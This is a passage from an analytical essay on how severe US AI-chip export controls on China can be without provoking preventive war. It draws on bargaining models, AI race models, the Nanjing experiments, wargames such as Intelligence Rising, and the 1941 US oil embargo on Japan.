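Higher Chinese spending on chips would not show that this had happened. In an invented example, China buys 100 chips at a price of 1, and a control then doubles the price. If China now buys 70, its spending rises from 100 to 140 while its supply of new chips falls by 30 per cent. However, Kustra's model leaves out what the extra money may achieve over time. Spending on Chinese factories today could make chips cheaper in ten years, and a control that worked at first would then have helped create a supplier outside American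 control.

*Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution* (Davis, 2019) models sanctions aimed at particular groups. A government that can easily move money between groups will compensate the ones a sanction hits, so Davis concludes that targeted sanctions work best against states with little capacity to redistribute. Beijing can easily subsidise its AI laboratories and spread their losses across taxpayers, so hurting a few firms is unlikely to change its policy. Subsidies help less against export controls, because Beijing can't buy lithography machines that no one is allowed to sell.

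Kustra's model also helps explain why Washington has made no general demand of Beijing. If a restriction itself shrinks the disputed policy, the sender benefits without a concession, and a warning only gives the target more time. In one large dataset that Kustra cites, 34 per cent of sanctions came without a prior threat. However, the target in the model can rearrange its budget but cannot attack, so the model sets no upper limit on severity.

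Even if controls push China to spend more on weapons, that need not make war more likely. *Military Spending and War* compares defence budgets and conflicts over 75 years and finds that higher spending did not affect the risk of conflict in the short run and reduced it slightly in the long run. This is only modestly reassuring, because the reduction was concentrated in internal conflicts with non-state groups and higher spending made wars bloodier.

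### Trade that makes war costly

Chip controls also cut trade between the two rivals, which has an effect that the preventive war model leaves out. In *Towards Rationalizing the Use of Economic Sanctions*, Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024) observe that most research on sanctions tries to measure their economic effects. In *Can sanctions deter wars?*, Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2026) estimate how those effects change the probability of war, using Russia and Ukraine as their case.

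In this model, two governments try to settle a dispute with a payment from one to the other. Each knows privately how much a war would cost it, and each has a reason to misstate the amount to get better terms. Sometimes their claims are incompatible and they fight. The probability of peace is the square of the two countries' combined cost of war divided by a measure of uncertainty, up to a maximum of 1. Because of the square, if the combined cost is only just high enough to make peace certain, a 2.5 per cent fall in it creates a 5 per cent chance of war.

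Ukraine halved its imports from Russia after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. By one estimate, this reduced the consumption Ukraine would lose in a war by almost two percentage points and increased the probability of war by more than five percentage points. With less to lose, Ukraine had less reason to make concessions.

They also simulate what would have happened if other countries had credibly announced in 2021 that an invasion would bring the sanctions Russia faced by 2024. In the model, the probability of peace returns to its level before 2014. The same measures can therefore raise or lower the risk of war depending on when they apply. Sanctions that begin only if the target attacks increase its economic loss from attacking, while sanctions already in place reduce the trade it still has to lose.

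The estimates favour threatening to end chip sales over ending them, but they depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Mayer and colleagues assume that the probability of war was exactly zero in 1995, after Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders. They also calculate the cost of war from events after February 2022, although Russian leaders may have expected a shorter and cheaper invasion. A threat to punish an invasion deters a government less if it expects to win before the punishment begins to hurt.

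The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about chips because each leaves out the other's main factor. In McCormack and Pascoe's model, sanctions work by changing future military power, which stays fixed in the Russia–Ukraine model. Denying China advanced chips could prevent more danger than the lost trade creates if the chips matter greatly for military power. If they matter little, Washington gives up some of the trade that discourages war and gets very little in return. A ban limited to AI chips affects a small part of US–China trade, so it should weaken that restraint much less than a general break in trade would.

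### When a laggard speeds up

A target that would never go to war over sanctions may still respond to them by racing. Economists have long used models of patent races to study how effort depends on the gap between two competitors. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers found that both sides try hardest when they are close together, that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that a follower who is far behind gets discouraged.

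If winning is worth 100 and extra effort costs 10, a laggard just behind the leader has reason to make the effort, since it might raise its chance of winning from 35 to 50 per cent, a gain worth 15. A laggard far behind might raise its chance only from 5 to 7 per cent, a gain worth 2, so it does not make the effort. By this reasoning, a control that widens the gap should make the race less intense.

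How discouraged the laggard is depends on the stakes. If winning is worth 1,000, perhaps because the laggard thinks its survival depends on it, those two percentage points are worth 20 and it makes the effort. A company far behind in a patent race can move on to another product, but a government that expects its rival to dominate it has no comparable alternative.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models AI development as a race in which each team has some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety. The team with the most capability left wins, and its level of safety is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

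Suppose two teams both know that the leader is ahead by *Δ*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − *Δ*, and overtaking is then worth roughly *s* − *Δ* to the laggard. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the laggard overtakes whenever *s* is greater than *Δ/e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose and still stay ahead is therefore *Δ/e*, or full safety if *Δ/e* is 1 or more.

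If enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster. A control that doubles the gap to 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.8. But if the same control convinces Chinese leaders that an American victory would be as bad as a disaster, enmity rises to 1 and the safety level drops back to 0.4, leaving the risk unchanged even though the American lead has doubled. A control that increased enmity proportionally more than it widened the gap would make a disaster more likely.

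A weak control can also increase the danger if China would otherwise lead. Suppose China would be ahead by 0.3 and a control brings the two sides level. Neither can then spare anything for safety without losing. A harsher control that put the United States ahead by 0.4 would be safer in this model than one that produced a tie, as long as enmity stayed the same.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger from a race can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close knows exactly how much safety it must give up. In Debs and Monteiro's model, however, openness reduces the risk of preventive war. A chip count could therefore reassure a government that was considering an attack but also encourage that government's laboratories to take fewer safety precautions.

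None of these race models treats compute as a supply that another state can cut off, so they leave out the effects of a cut-off. A control announced in advance sets a deadline, so a laboratory might stockpile chips and start a large training run early. A shortage may also increase the share of a laboratory's compute that safety work takes up. If testing a model properly takes 20 units of compute, it uses a fifth of a supply of 100 units but two fifths of a supply of 50. But a laboratory without enough chips to train a dangerous model cannot build one by skipping tests.

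### From chips to military power

According to Peace Science Digest, a sanction in McCormack and Pascoe's model must reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power to the sender. Chip controls reduce consumption in both, because American firms lose sales and Chinese firms pay more for computing. It is unknown how much they shift military power to the United States, and any calculation of the right severity depends on this.

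A chip affects a war only through several steps. It first has to contribute to a better model, though better algorithms can partly replace chips. Armed forces then have to find a use for the model, connect it to their sensors and weapons, and trust it in combat. An army that does this badly may gain little from a large data centre. The military value of chips could also rise sharply once AI passes some threshold of capability. If a superintelligent system gave its owner a decisive advantage, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, a modest shortage of chips at the wrong time could matter more than all of a country's other weapons.

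Return to the example in which China's chance of winning would reach 0.60 without controls and has to end up between 0.23 and 0.55. The safe range of severity depends on how much of that chance China loses with each 10 per cent cut in its compute:

| Loss for each 10 per cent cut in compute | Smallest cut that removes the US motive to attack | Largest cut that gives China no motive to attack |
|---|---|---|
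| 0.01 | 50 per cent | No limit: even a total ban is safe |
| 0.05 | 10 per cent | About 74 per cent |
| 0.20 | 2.5 per cent | About 19 per cent |

No single control is safe in all three cases. A 50 per cent cut in chips is only just enough in the top row and far too much in the bottom one. A sender that does not know which row applies cannot ensure safety by choosing a moderate cut, because that cut could cause a trivial or a catastrophic loss of power. High costs of war would ease the problem by giving both sides more reason to tolerate a decline.

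The formula also assumes that a country that wins a war avoids the decline it feared. If China fought over chips and won, it would still need American chip designs and Dutch lithography machines, and it might end up with neither. Chinese leaders who understood this would tolerate harsher controls than the formula implies. They would tolerate less if war seemed likely to set the United States back just as far, because the model depends on the balance between the two countries.

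Finally, both states in the model agree on the numbers, but real governments may disagree even about which row of the table applies to them. American officials who think AI will matter only moderately in war might cut China's compute by half and think the cut barely sufficient. If Chinese leaders expect AI to decide future wars, they would see the same cut as far more than they can accept.

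## Laboratory games, survey experiments and wargames

In a formal model, a declining state calculates whether war would leave it better off and acts on the result. People often behave differently, and economists have paid some of them to play a model as a game. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had 470 university students in Nanjing bargain in pairs, one as a rising power and the other as a declining one.

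In each of the game's two stages, the players divide 10 tokens. The rising player proposes a division, and the declining player accepts it or fights. A fight in either stage ends the game and cancels any earlier division. Each player then loses 5 tokens, and the winner receives a prize of 20. The declining player has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30 per cent chance in the second.

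An immediate attack is therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens on average to the declining player. Peace is worth 10 at most, because the rising player has only 10 tokens to offer in the first stage and no reason to offer any in the second. By then a fight is worth 20 × 0.3 − 5 = 1 to the declining player, who would also lose the 10 tokens already accepted. A promise of two tokens from the second stage would prevent the war, but nothing obliges the rising player to keep it.

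Only the declining player can attack, so it never has to fear that the other side will strike first. It therefore has a preventive motive to attack but no preemptive one.

### What the students did

Abbink and colleagues ran seven versions of the game and counted how often the declining player attacked in the first stage. Each student played 20 rounds, in most versions with a new partner each time. A typical session lasted an hour and paid about 64 yuan ($10).

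| Version | Difference from the basic game | Attacks predicted by theory | Attacks observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | None | 100% | 56.6% |
| Weaker start | Declining player's first-stage chance of winning is 70%, not 80% | 0% | 41.0% |
| Binding promise | Rising player has to keep its promise about the second stage | 0% | 44.3% |
| Conversation | Players exchange messages for two minutes before each round | 100% | 28.9% |
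| Same partner | Pairs and roles stay fixed for all 20 rounds | 100% | 37.4% |
| Costly war | A fight costs each player 9 tokens | 0% | 26.8% |
| Cheap war | A fight costs each player 1 token | 100% | 71.8% |

Changing the payoffs moved the students in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. The first two versions differed by about 16 percentage points instead of 100. If governments behave like this, a formula that puts China's breaking point at a 23 per cent chance of winning identifies where war becomes more likely, but there is still some risk of war on the safe side of that point.

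Risk aversion is probably part of the explanation. An attack in the basic game has an 80% chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20% chance of losing 5, and many people would prefer a guaranteed 10.

Fairness seems to matter as well. When war was costly, an offer of seven tokens should have been enough to keep the peace, yet declining players held out for all ten. They attacked only 7.8 per cent of the time when they got ten, and rising players learned to offer it, so attacks almost disappeared in the later rounds. In the basic game, some declining players fought in the second stage, when they could expect to win only one token, nearly always after offers that added up to less than half of the total. A sender that offers its rival slightly more than the rival could win by fighting may therefore be refused.

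The cost of war had the largest effect, with a gap of 45 points between the costly and cheap versions. This supports the argument that nuclear weapons leave room for severe controls. But as Abbink and colleagues point out, losing a few yuan is very different from losing hundreds of millions of lives, and nobody knows how far the pattern holds as the stakes rise.

### Promises and conversation

In the basic game, the rising player also announced what it planned to offer in the second stage. The announcements had no detectable effect on attacks, as one would expect of non-binding promises.

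Binding promises helped, though less than they might have, because rising players often promised too little. They offered less than the necessary 11 tokens in 42 per cent of cases. Declining players attacked after 59.8 per cent of these low offers, compared with 31.8 per cent of offers of 11 or more. Being able to make binding promises left rising players no richer on average, while declining players gained about one and a half tokens per round. A sender might therefore see little reason to bind itself, although rising players also lost nothing by doing so.

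Free conversation helped players reach agreement more than binding promises did, which the theory can't explain. Players who could talk often agreed to split the 20 tokens equally, with the declining player sometimes getting ten and then nothing, and sometimes five in each stage. The second arrangement requires trust, since the rising player can keep all ten tokens in the second stage. Even so, declining players rejected a first offer of five only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent in the basic game.

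Playing the same partner repeatedly also reduced attacks, but a pair that fought in one round was much more likely to fight in the next. US–China relations are closer to this repeated game than to one-off encounters, so an early crisis over chips could make later ones harder to settle.

### Severity in the Nanjing game

Abbink and colleagues describe the second version as having a smaller shift in power, but they changed the declining player's strength before the shift. A chip control would mainly change that player's strength after the shift, and this stayed at 30 per cent in every version.

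Changing the declining player's later chance of winning would not have changed the theoretical prediction. A player with an 80 per cent chance today should attack whether its later chance is 30 per cent or 75 per cent, because the peaceful total is 10 tokens in both cases. With a 70 per cent chance today, it should accept 10 tokens even if its later chance is zero. This is because, under the game's rules, a late fight reopens the first division. If a late fight were only about the second 10 tokens, a milder decline could keep the peace, as it does in Powell's model.

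The game therefore supports the general logic of preventive war but does not show how severe sanctions or export controls can safely be. It also leaves out that these measures make one side the cause of the other's decline. The game's rules determined how the students' power shifted, so no student could blame a rival for it.

### Do sanctions provoke?

Blame could matter a great deal. Threats and force often seem to strengthen a target's resolve, even though they give it more to lose by resisting. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2021) calls this effect *provocation*.

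It is hard to tell from history whether an attack provokes a state into fighting harder. A state that fights harder after an attack may have been determined all along, which could be why its rival attacked. The state may also have learned something about the attacker from the attack, or be reluctant to write off what it has already lost. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang tried to exclude such explanations with survey experiments, in which researchers give randomly chosen groups of people different versions of a story and compare their answers. One method was a hypothetical natural experiment, a story in which something close to chance decides whether the harm occurs, so that the harm reveals little about how determined either side was beforehand.

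Dafoe and colleagues found strong evidence that provocation exists, but only suggestive evidence that honour, vengeance and reputation cause it. According to Peace Science Digest's *Threatened or Actual Harm Can Provoke an Adversary Rather Than Coerce Them*, an act is more likely to provoke if the target sees it as a challenge to its honour. If so, how officials present a chip control matters as well as how severe it is. A mild rule announced as a victory over China could cause more anger than a harsher one published quietly in a technical notice.

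The experiments dealt with threats and force in general, and export controls are much less violent. Research on trade is closer to the case of export controls. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) describes three survey experiments in China, in which US protectionism reduced Chinese citizens' support for trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation produced the same result. Some of the reaction was a desire to retaliate against the United States in particular.

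China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026) reports on a March 2026 opinion survey that included direct questions about export sanctions. It found that the Chinese public would support retaliating against new sanctions even if doing so harmed China's economy. The most popular response was restricting rare earth exports, ahead of investing in China's own chip industry. This looks like a desire to hurt the United States more than to recover from the harm, but respondents may just have remembered that rare earth restrictions worked in 2025. The survey was about trade retaliation, so it didn't measure support for a war.

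Gueorguiev's *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion* defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation and finds that it reflects internal factors more than a reaction to outside pressure. If this is right, milder controls would do little to make the public less hawkish. Respondents were also less emotional than the Chinese internet and media would suggest. However, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* finds that tension over tariffs and export controls notably affects how Chinese people see the United States. The two findings are compatible, since people can come to dislike a country without giving up on dealing with it. The Council also warns that surveys in China face problems with sampling, a closed media environment and self-censorship.

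Public anger may have some effect on Chinese policy, though this isn't obvious. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) give one reason to think so in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*. Using two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment, they argue that leaders who invoke foreign provocations face more public disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A Chinese government that denounces a chip rule as coercion may thus make it harder for itself to let the matter drop. But Beijing can choose how loudly to denounce a rule, or keep quiet about one it doesn't want to fight over.

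Survey experiments can also test promises. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* presented a representative sample of US citizens with a hypothetical coercive dispute between the United States and China. The results fit Pauly's assurance dilemma and imply that a powerful state needs a reputation for restraint. For chip controls, it would be useful to run the same test on people in China, the country the controls target.

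### When a survey and a wargame disagree

Survey respondents read a short scenario and choose a response, but they never have to deal with the other side's reply. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) put the same question to people in a survey and in a wargame and got different answers.

The survey experiment and the wargame both tested whether tailored nuclear weapons, such as precise low-yield warheads, make escalation more likely. In the survey experiment, these weapons led to a statistically significant increase in escalation, but the tendency was weaker in the wargame. In both, people used low-yield weapons as a substitute for larger ones.

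The wargame SIGNAL is an online board game for three players, each leading a country. Players use cards to build cities or to take conventional, nuclear and cyber action, and they can also trade, negotiate treaties and send one another private messages (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021, *Experiences with SIGNAL*). The rules are fixed, so no umpire has to interpret a move, and the software records everything. Reddie and Goldblum compared games with and without tailored weapons.

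Perhaps the players were more careful because they had something to lose and an opponent who could hit back. Or the effect may have been just as real in the wargame but harder to detect, since three people bargaining and deceiving one another produce much noisier data than a questionnaire. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about survey evidence on provocation, because respondents who favour retaliation against the United States might choose differently if they then had to face the American response.

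SIGNAL was able to run many sessions because it did not require expert players. Most of the sessions recorded for research involved paid participants, and about a third of all players were unpaid members of the public. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) made the opposite choice and recruited national security professionals.

Lin-Greenberg started from two incidents in 2015. Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet with a crew, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Lin-Greenberg ran the same imaginary crisis several times with different players, changing only whether the American aircraft that the enemy shot down had people on board. The games and a survey experiment with military officers supported his theory that states respond with more restraint to the loss of a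 drone.

The two methods agreed in this case, so surveys don't always mislead. The finding also gives some reason to think that chip controls are less provocative than military acts with similar strategic effects, because they kill nobody. But the inference from aircraft to chip controls is weak, because losing one drone does not threaten a country with years of decline, as chip controls might.

### An economic war over Taiwan

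The wargames closest to the dispute over chips are also the least controlled. *America Needs a Single Integrated Operational Plan for Economic Conflict With China* (Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2023) describes an exercise on economic conflict between the two countries that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran in June 2023. The participants included economists, former policymakers and business leaders.

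In the scenario, Taiwan has elected a president who advocates a separate identity, and Beijing has responded with military exercises and customs rules that disrupt the island's trade. The US president wants economic options and no war. The teams made three moves, each covering a year:

- In 2025, the United States raised tariffs on Chinese high-tech sectors and expanded financial sanctions. China restricted exports of industrial inputs, including chemicals that drug makers need, and sold American financial assets.
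- In 2026, the United States froze some Chinese bank assets, restricted exports of high-tech components and services, and persuaded its allies to stop direct investment in China. China spent more at home and worked with India, Russia and others to get around the sanctions.
- In 2027, China offered a way out that involved some symbolic loss of sovereignty for Taiwan. It also considered further export bans that one participant called a "murder-suicide package", and the American side backed military escorts for ships bound for Taiwan.

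The exercise stopped there, and it was unclear whether the conflict would turn military or Taiwan would give in.

Misunderstanding drove some of the escalation. China may have sold its American assets to protect itself, but the sale added to the impression that it was attacking. It later offered Europe better trade terms while hinting that it might support Russia's war in Ukraine. The Europeans noticed the threat far more than the offer, and increased their support for Taiwan. If real governments react the same way, a sender can't assume that a concession will offset a new restriction announced at the same time.

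In MIT's economic model, China's GDP in 2027 was 11 per cent below its expected level, compared with 4 per cent for the United States and 32 per cent for Taiwan. After the first year, the Chinese team struggled to find new ways to hurt the United States without doing as much damage to China. China has done better in reality, winning a concession in 2025 by limiting exports of rare earth magnets.

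Gilboy and Heginbotham conclude that gradual sanctions deter poorly, and that heavy sanctions applied early and all at once would have the greatest effect. One exercise cannot establish this. The American team escalated gradually and China did not back down, but nobody replayed the crisis with heavy sanctions at the start. Heavy early sanctions might have ended the crisis in the first year, or they might have brought the naval escorts and the "murder-suicide" option forward by two years.

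Their advice is also about a different kind of sanction. To deter China, they want Washington to tell it in advance what sanctions it would face for economically coercing Taiwan. Mayer and colleagues' model of Russia and Ukraine also favours sanctions announced beforehand. This argument doesn't support a standing chip ban that China can't avoid by leaving Taiwan alone.

### Intelligence Rising

In another wargame, Intelligence Rising, teams playing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies compete to build *radically transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) look back on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

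Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses up to two actions of any kind, such as passing a law or blockading an island, and decides how to divide its AI research effort. It can keep some of these choices secret. All teams commit before they learn what the others have done. A facilitator then works out the results from dice rolls and each team's economic, military, cyber and diplomatic strength. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, another roll partly determines whether the system is safe.

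In "quite a few" games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Many of these attacks were cyber operations, but some games ended in conventional war and a few in the use of nuclear weapons. The losing side tended to see the rival's AI as a threat to its existence, especially if no treaty protected its independence. Military conflict never improved the outcome. The facilitators say they now worry much more about a war over AI than before they ran the games.

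Chips were a frequent source of conflict. In about a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded to seize TSMC's factories. This set American companies back, and could help China if it got the factories running again. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress but did not stop it, and made the game world less stable. Fighting over Taiwan was usually important but not decisive.

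Racing was even more common than fighting. Companies urged governments to take AI safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. Facilitators offered almost every team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety reasons. No team took it, even though many players had a background in AI safety.

The attacks in these games can't be traced to chip controls, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not compare games with harsh controls to games with mild ones or none, and a country can fall behind for many reasons. The games are therefore at most suggestive evidence that a control severe enough to leave China far behind would make a Chinese attack more likely. They also don't show whether a side that was slightly behind attacked more or less often than one that was hopelessly behind, which a government would need to know when deciding how severe to make its controls.

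Some of the violence may come from the format. In a game that lasts an afternoon, a player who attacks on the last turn never faces the consequences. The Nanjing students attacked less often when they had to keep playing with the same partner. The designers also made AI progress faster than they thought likely, and they gave each team a score for military power, which encourages players to use it.

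The players were also an unusual group, since most lived in Europe or North America and many were working or training in AI. Five of the games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI catastrophes. People who believe that advanced AI could end the world may find it natural to start a war over it. Many players were also more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, so a "Chinese" invasion of Taiwan often reflected what Westerners expect Beijing to do.

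Finally, the facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of moves and then wrote the study. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and they mostly describe how often things happened in words such as "often" and "usually". Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these problems. The games still provide a list of things that can go wrong, including some that a formal model would miss. For example, only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to build the most advanced AI jointly, and in those games at least one team usually tried to cheat in secret.

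### Testing severity in a wargame

None of these wargames varied the severity of a sanction while keeping everything else the same. Reddie and Goldblum varied which nuclear weapons players had, and Lin-Greenberg varied whether an aircraft had a crew. The MIT exercise ran only once, and players in Intelligence Rising could impose whatever restrictions they liked.

Researchers could easily adapt Lin-Greenberg's method. They would give each group of players the same crisis, choose at random whether Washington has banned only the best AI chip, all AI chips, or all AI chips and the tools to make them, and record whether the team playing China retaliates, speeds up its AI programme or attacks. They could also give that team accurate figures for its expected decline in some games and only rumours in others, to show how much its response depends on fear of further restrictions.

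The obstacle is the number of games needed. Whetzel and colleagues explain that smaller effects take more sessions to detect. If a mild control led to an attack in 20 per cent of games and a harsh one in 40 per cent, the standard formula implies that researchers would need about 80 games with each control to have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43 games in total. If the harsher control raised the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to 2 per cent, which would be alarming in the real world, researchers would need more than 2,000 games with each.

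## Historical cases and statistical studies of sanctions before wars

A few real governments have faced the choice that these games imitate. The most familiar case is Japan, which attacked the United States in December 1941, a little over four months after Washington cut off its oil.

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and its ships and aircraft depended on foreign fuel. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) reports that Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil and bought at least three quarters of those imports from the United States. The Roosevelt administration opposed the war in China but was unwilling to fight over it, so it used trade to put pressure on Japan.

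### From aviation fuel to a full embargo

In July 1940 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau proposed stopping all oil shipments to Japan. Sumner Welles, the acting secretary of state, objected that this could drive Japan into war with Britain. President Roosevelt chose a narrower measure, which required exporters to get a licence for aviation fuel rated 87 octane or higher (Jaeik Ahn, *From a Japanese Asset Freeze to a De Facto Japanese Embargo*, 2024). American military aircraft used 100-octane fuel, so the limit protected their supply while leaving Japan free to buy grades slightly below 87 octane.

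Between July 1940 and January 1941, the United States sold Japan 3.4 million barrels of ordinary petrol, about five times the 1939 average. American officials also noticed that Japanese buyers were importing aviation fuel mixed with ordinary fuel and separating the two in Japan. Nvidia similarly worked around a technical threshold in 2022, when it responded to the first chip rule by designing products that fell just within its limits.

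The restrictions on metals did more damage. In September 1940 Washington banned exports of scrap iron, and Japanese steel mills had to run well below capacity. By January 1941 the ban also covered iron ore, steel, copper, zinc and nickel. Japan did not attack the United States over any of these measures, though it joined a military alliance with Germany and Italy the same month as the scrap ban.

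In the spring of 1941, two American government studies examined what would happen if the oil stopped as well. They concluded that Japan had enough oil stored for about two years of war, and that its only option would be to occupy the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. They also found that only a ban on all oil products would hurt Japan seriously.

On 2 July Japan's leaders decided to occupy southern Indochina, which would put their forces within reach of the Dutch oilfields and British Malaya. Washington learned of the plan, and on 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. A Japanese importer then needed two permits, one to export the oil and one to pay for it with frozen dollars. An order of 1 August banned exports of aviation fuel and capped those of other oil products at their level before the war in China, so in principle Japan could still buy some oil.

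In practice Japan could not buy the oil, because the committee responsible for releasing the dollars to pay for it, led by Assistant Secretary of State Dean Acheson, left Japanese requests unanswered. By mid-August exporters held licences for only $180,000 of the $2.1 million of oil that Japan had applied to buy, and Acheson was blocking payment even for that. Britain and the Dutch colonial government also stopped their sales. Jeffrey Record estimates that the three governments' measures together destroyed between 50 and 75 per cent of Japan's foreign trade.

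### How long the oil would last

Japan's fuel stocks would cover 18 to 24 months of normal use, or less if it began a major campaign. Civilians felt the shortage at once. *The Russian Sanctions Regime and the Risk of Catastrophic Success* (Sand and Freeman, 2022) describes sewage piling up in Tokyo that August because the lorries that removed it had no fuel. In September the war minister told students to economise, according to JACAR, a Japanese archive of historical records.

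The head of the national planning board told a conference before the emperor on 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even if civilian use were strictly controlled. Two months later Prime Minister Hideki Tojo estimated that the armed forces had enough fuel for two years, and feared that Japan would then become a "third-class nation". The estimates differ by more than a year, but under either one the navy would grow weaker every month that Japan waited.

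Washington wanted Japan to leave China and Indochina and abandon its alliance with Germany before trade could resume. Japanese leaders feared they would have to give up Manchuria and Korea next, a clear example of Pauly's assurance dilemma. In August they proposed a meeting between Roosevelt and Tojo's predecessor, Fumimaro Konoe, but it never took place.

Japan's leaders then chose a war that many of them expected to lose if it lasted. According to Sand and Freeman, the cabinet had received an analysis with the "unequivocal conclusion" that Japan could not win. The plan was to seize the Dutch East Indies, Malaya and the Philippines, protect that advance by raiding the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, and make the American counteroffensive across the Pacific so bloody that the Americans would give up. In the terms of Powell's model, a poor chance of winning in 1941 was worth more than the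 almost nonexistent chance Japan expected to have in 1943.

### Did the embargo cause the attack?

Record argues that the embargo provoked Japan, and calls the sanctions of summer 1941 tantamount to an act of war. The timing supports him. Brent Lawniczak reports in the Journal of Advanced Military Studies (2023) that 18 months of sanctions reduced Japanese trade by 20 to 25 per cent. If those months are counted from January 1940, when Japan's commercial treaty with the United States lapsed, they end with the freeze. Japan tolerated that loss but went to war within five months of the freeze, which cut its trade much further.

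Two other events in the same period could each also help explain why Japan turned south. Germany defeated France and the Netherlands in 1940, which left their Asian colonies poorly defended. In June 1941 it invaded the Soviet Union, Japan's main rival to the north.

Some historians think war was coming anyway and the embargo only affected when it began. Japan had claimed Southeast Asia as part of its sphere in August 1940, and it decided to occupy southern Indochina before the freeze. Record himself thinks war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941. Ahn argues that the two governments had incompatible plans for East Asia and that American leaders no longer believed diplomacy could reconcile them. By August 1941, Secretary of State Cordell Hull thought only force would stop Japan and mainly wanted to delay a clash until the war in Europe was decided.

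But the date may have mattered a great deal. By early December the German army had stalled outside Moscow. If Japan had still been receiving enough oil to wait until spring, its leaders would have seen that Germany might lose, and some of them might have changed their minds. Nobody can test this, but a measure that brings a war forward can cause a war that delay might have prevented.

American officials also took too much reassurance from the first few weeks of the oil embargo on Japan. In a 1941 memo, the State Department judged that Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely, for the time being, to respond to an oil embargo with a prompt attack on the Dutch East Indies. This was correct for only a few months. Ahn suggests that Japan's offer of a summit then reassured Roosevelt's government, because the pressure seemed to be working without leading to war. Japan still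 had more than a year's supply of oil at that point. Krainin's model of delayed wars implies that a target's calm soon after a new restriction is weak evidence that it will stay calm.

### Who decided how harsh the embargo would be

Historians also disagree about whether Roosevelt wanted an embargo this severe. On 18 July he had told his cabinet that cutting off oil exports could lead Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies and spread the war across the Pacific. He spoke of putting a noose around Japan's neck and giving it "a jerk now and then". In Record's account, Acheson and other hardliners used their control of the permits to turn a partial restriction into a total one. Roosevelt learned of this after meeting Churchill in August and chose not to reverse it.

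Ahn rejects the idea that officials overrode the president. Notes from the 24 July cabinet meeting show that Roosevelt did not want to exempt oil from the freeze and wanted a policy officials could change from day to day without a new order. On 31 July Welles told him in writing that Japan's applications were on hold. When the Japanese ambassador complained to Roosevelt and Hull on 28 August, neither restored the sales.

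This evidence makes it hard to believe that Acheson deceived Roosevelt, but it doesn't prove that Roosevelt wanted a total embargo in July. Japan had still not attacked by late August, so he may have accepted an embargo then that he would have refused a month earlier.

On either account, the embargo was stricter in practice than the published order, which still allowed Japan some oil. Chip controls leave officials similar discretion. A rule that promises case-by-case review could permit most sales or none, and Beijing will judge it by the shipments that arrive. An official who delays licences to look tough could make a control harsher than the president intended.

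### The drive for self-sufficiency

Japan feared being cut off from foreign supplies even before the embargo. Nicholas Mulder's *The Economic Weapon* (2022), a history of sanctions between the world wars, argues that the threat of economic blockade pushed Germany, Italy and Japan to seek self-sufficiency, partly through conquest. Kavakli's *Sanctions and Conflict* similarly argues that the League of Nations' 1935 sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia failed to reverse the invasion, but that Germany and Japan took them as a warning and worked harder to free themselves from foreign suppliers.

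The League's sanctions left out oil, so they were too mild to stop Italy, but they were still alarming enough to put other potential targets on guard. Kavakli thinks something similar happened after 2022, when China and India learned from the sanctions on Russia that financial ties to the West made them vulnerable.

The League's sanctions cannot explain all of Japan's conquests, since Japan had already seized Manchuria in 1931. More plausibly, they made existing plans more urgent. It also matters which goods are restricted. A country with little oil of its own had few ways to become self-sufficient without taking someone else's, whereas a country that lacks advanced chips can try to build its own industry without new territory, as China is doing.

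Kavakli warns that a full trade embargo, a far harsher measure than chip controls, could threaten the survival of China's regime and trigger a military response while Beijing still believed it could win.

### Isolation in the middle of a war

The political scientist Erik Sand argues in *Desperate Measures* (2020) that economic isolation may not end a war but can push a state at war into riskier strategies. In their article on Russia, he and Suzanne Freeman explain that economic pressure works slowly, so leaders can see a crisis coming well before it arrives. Once the crisis seems inevitable, even a small chance of escaping it may look better than waiting.

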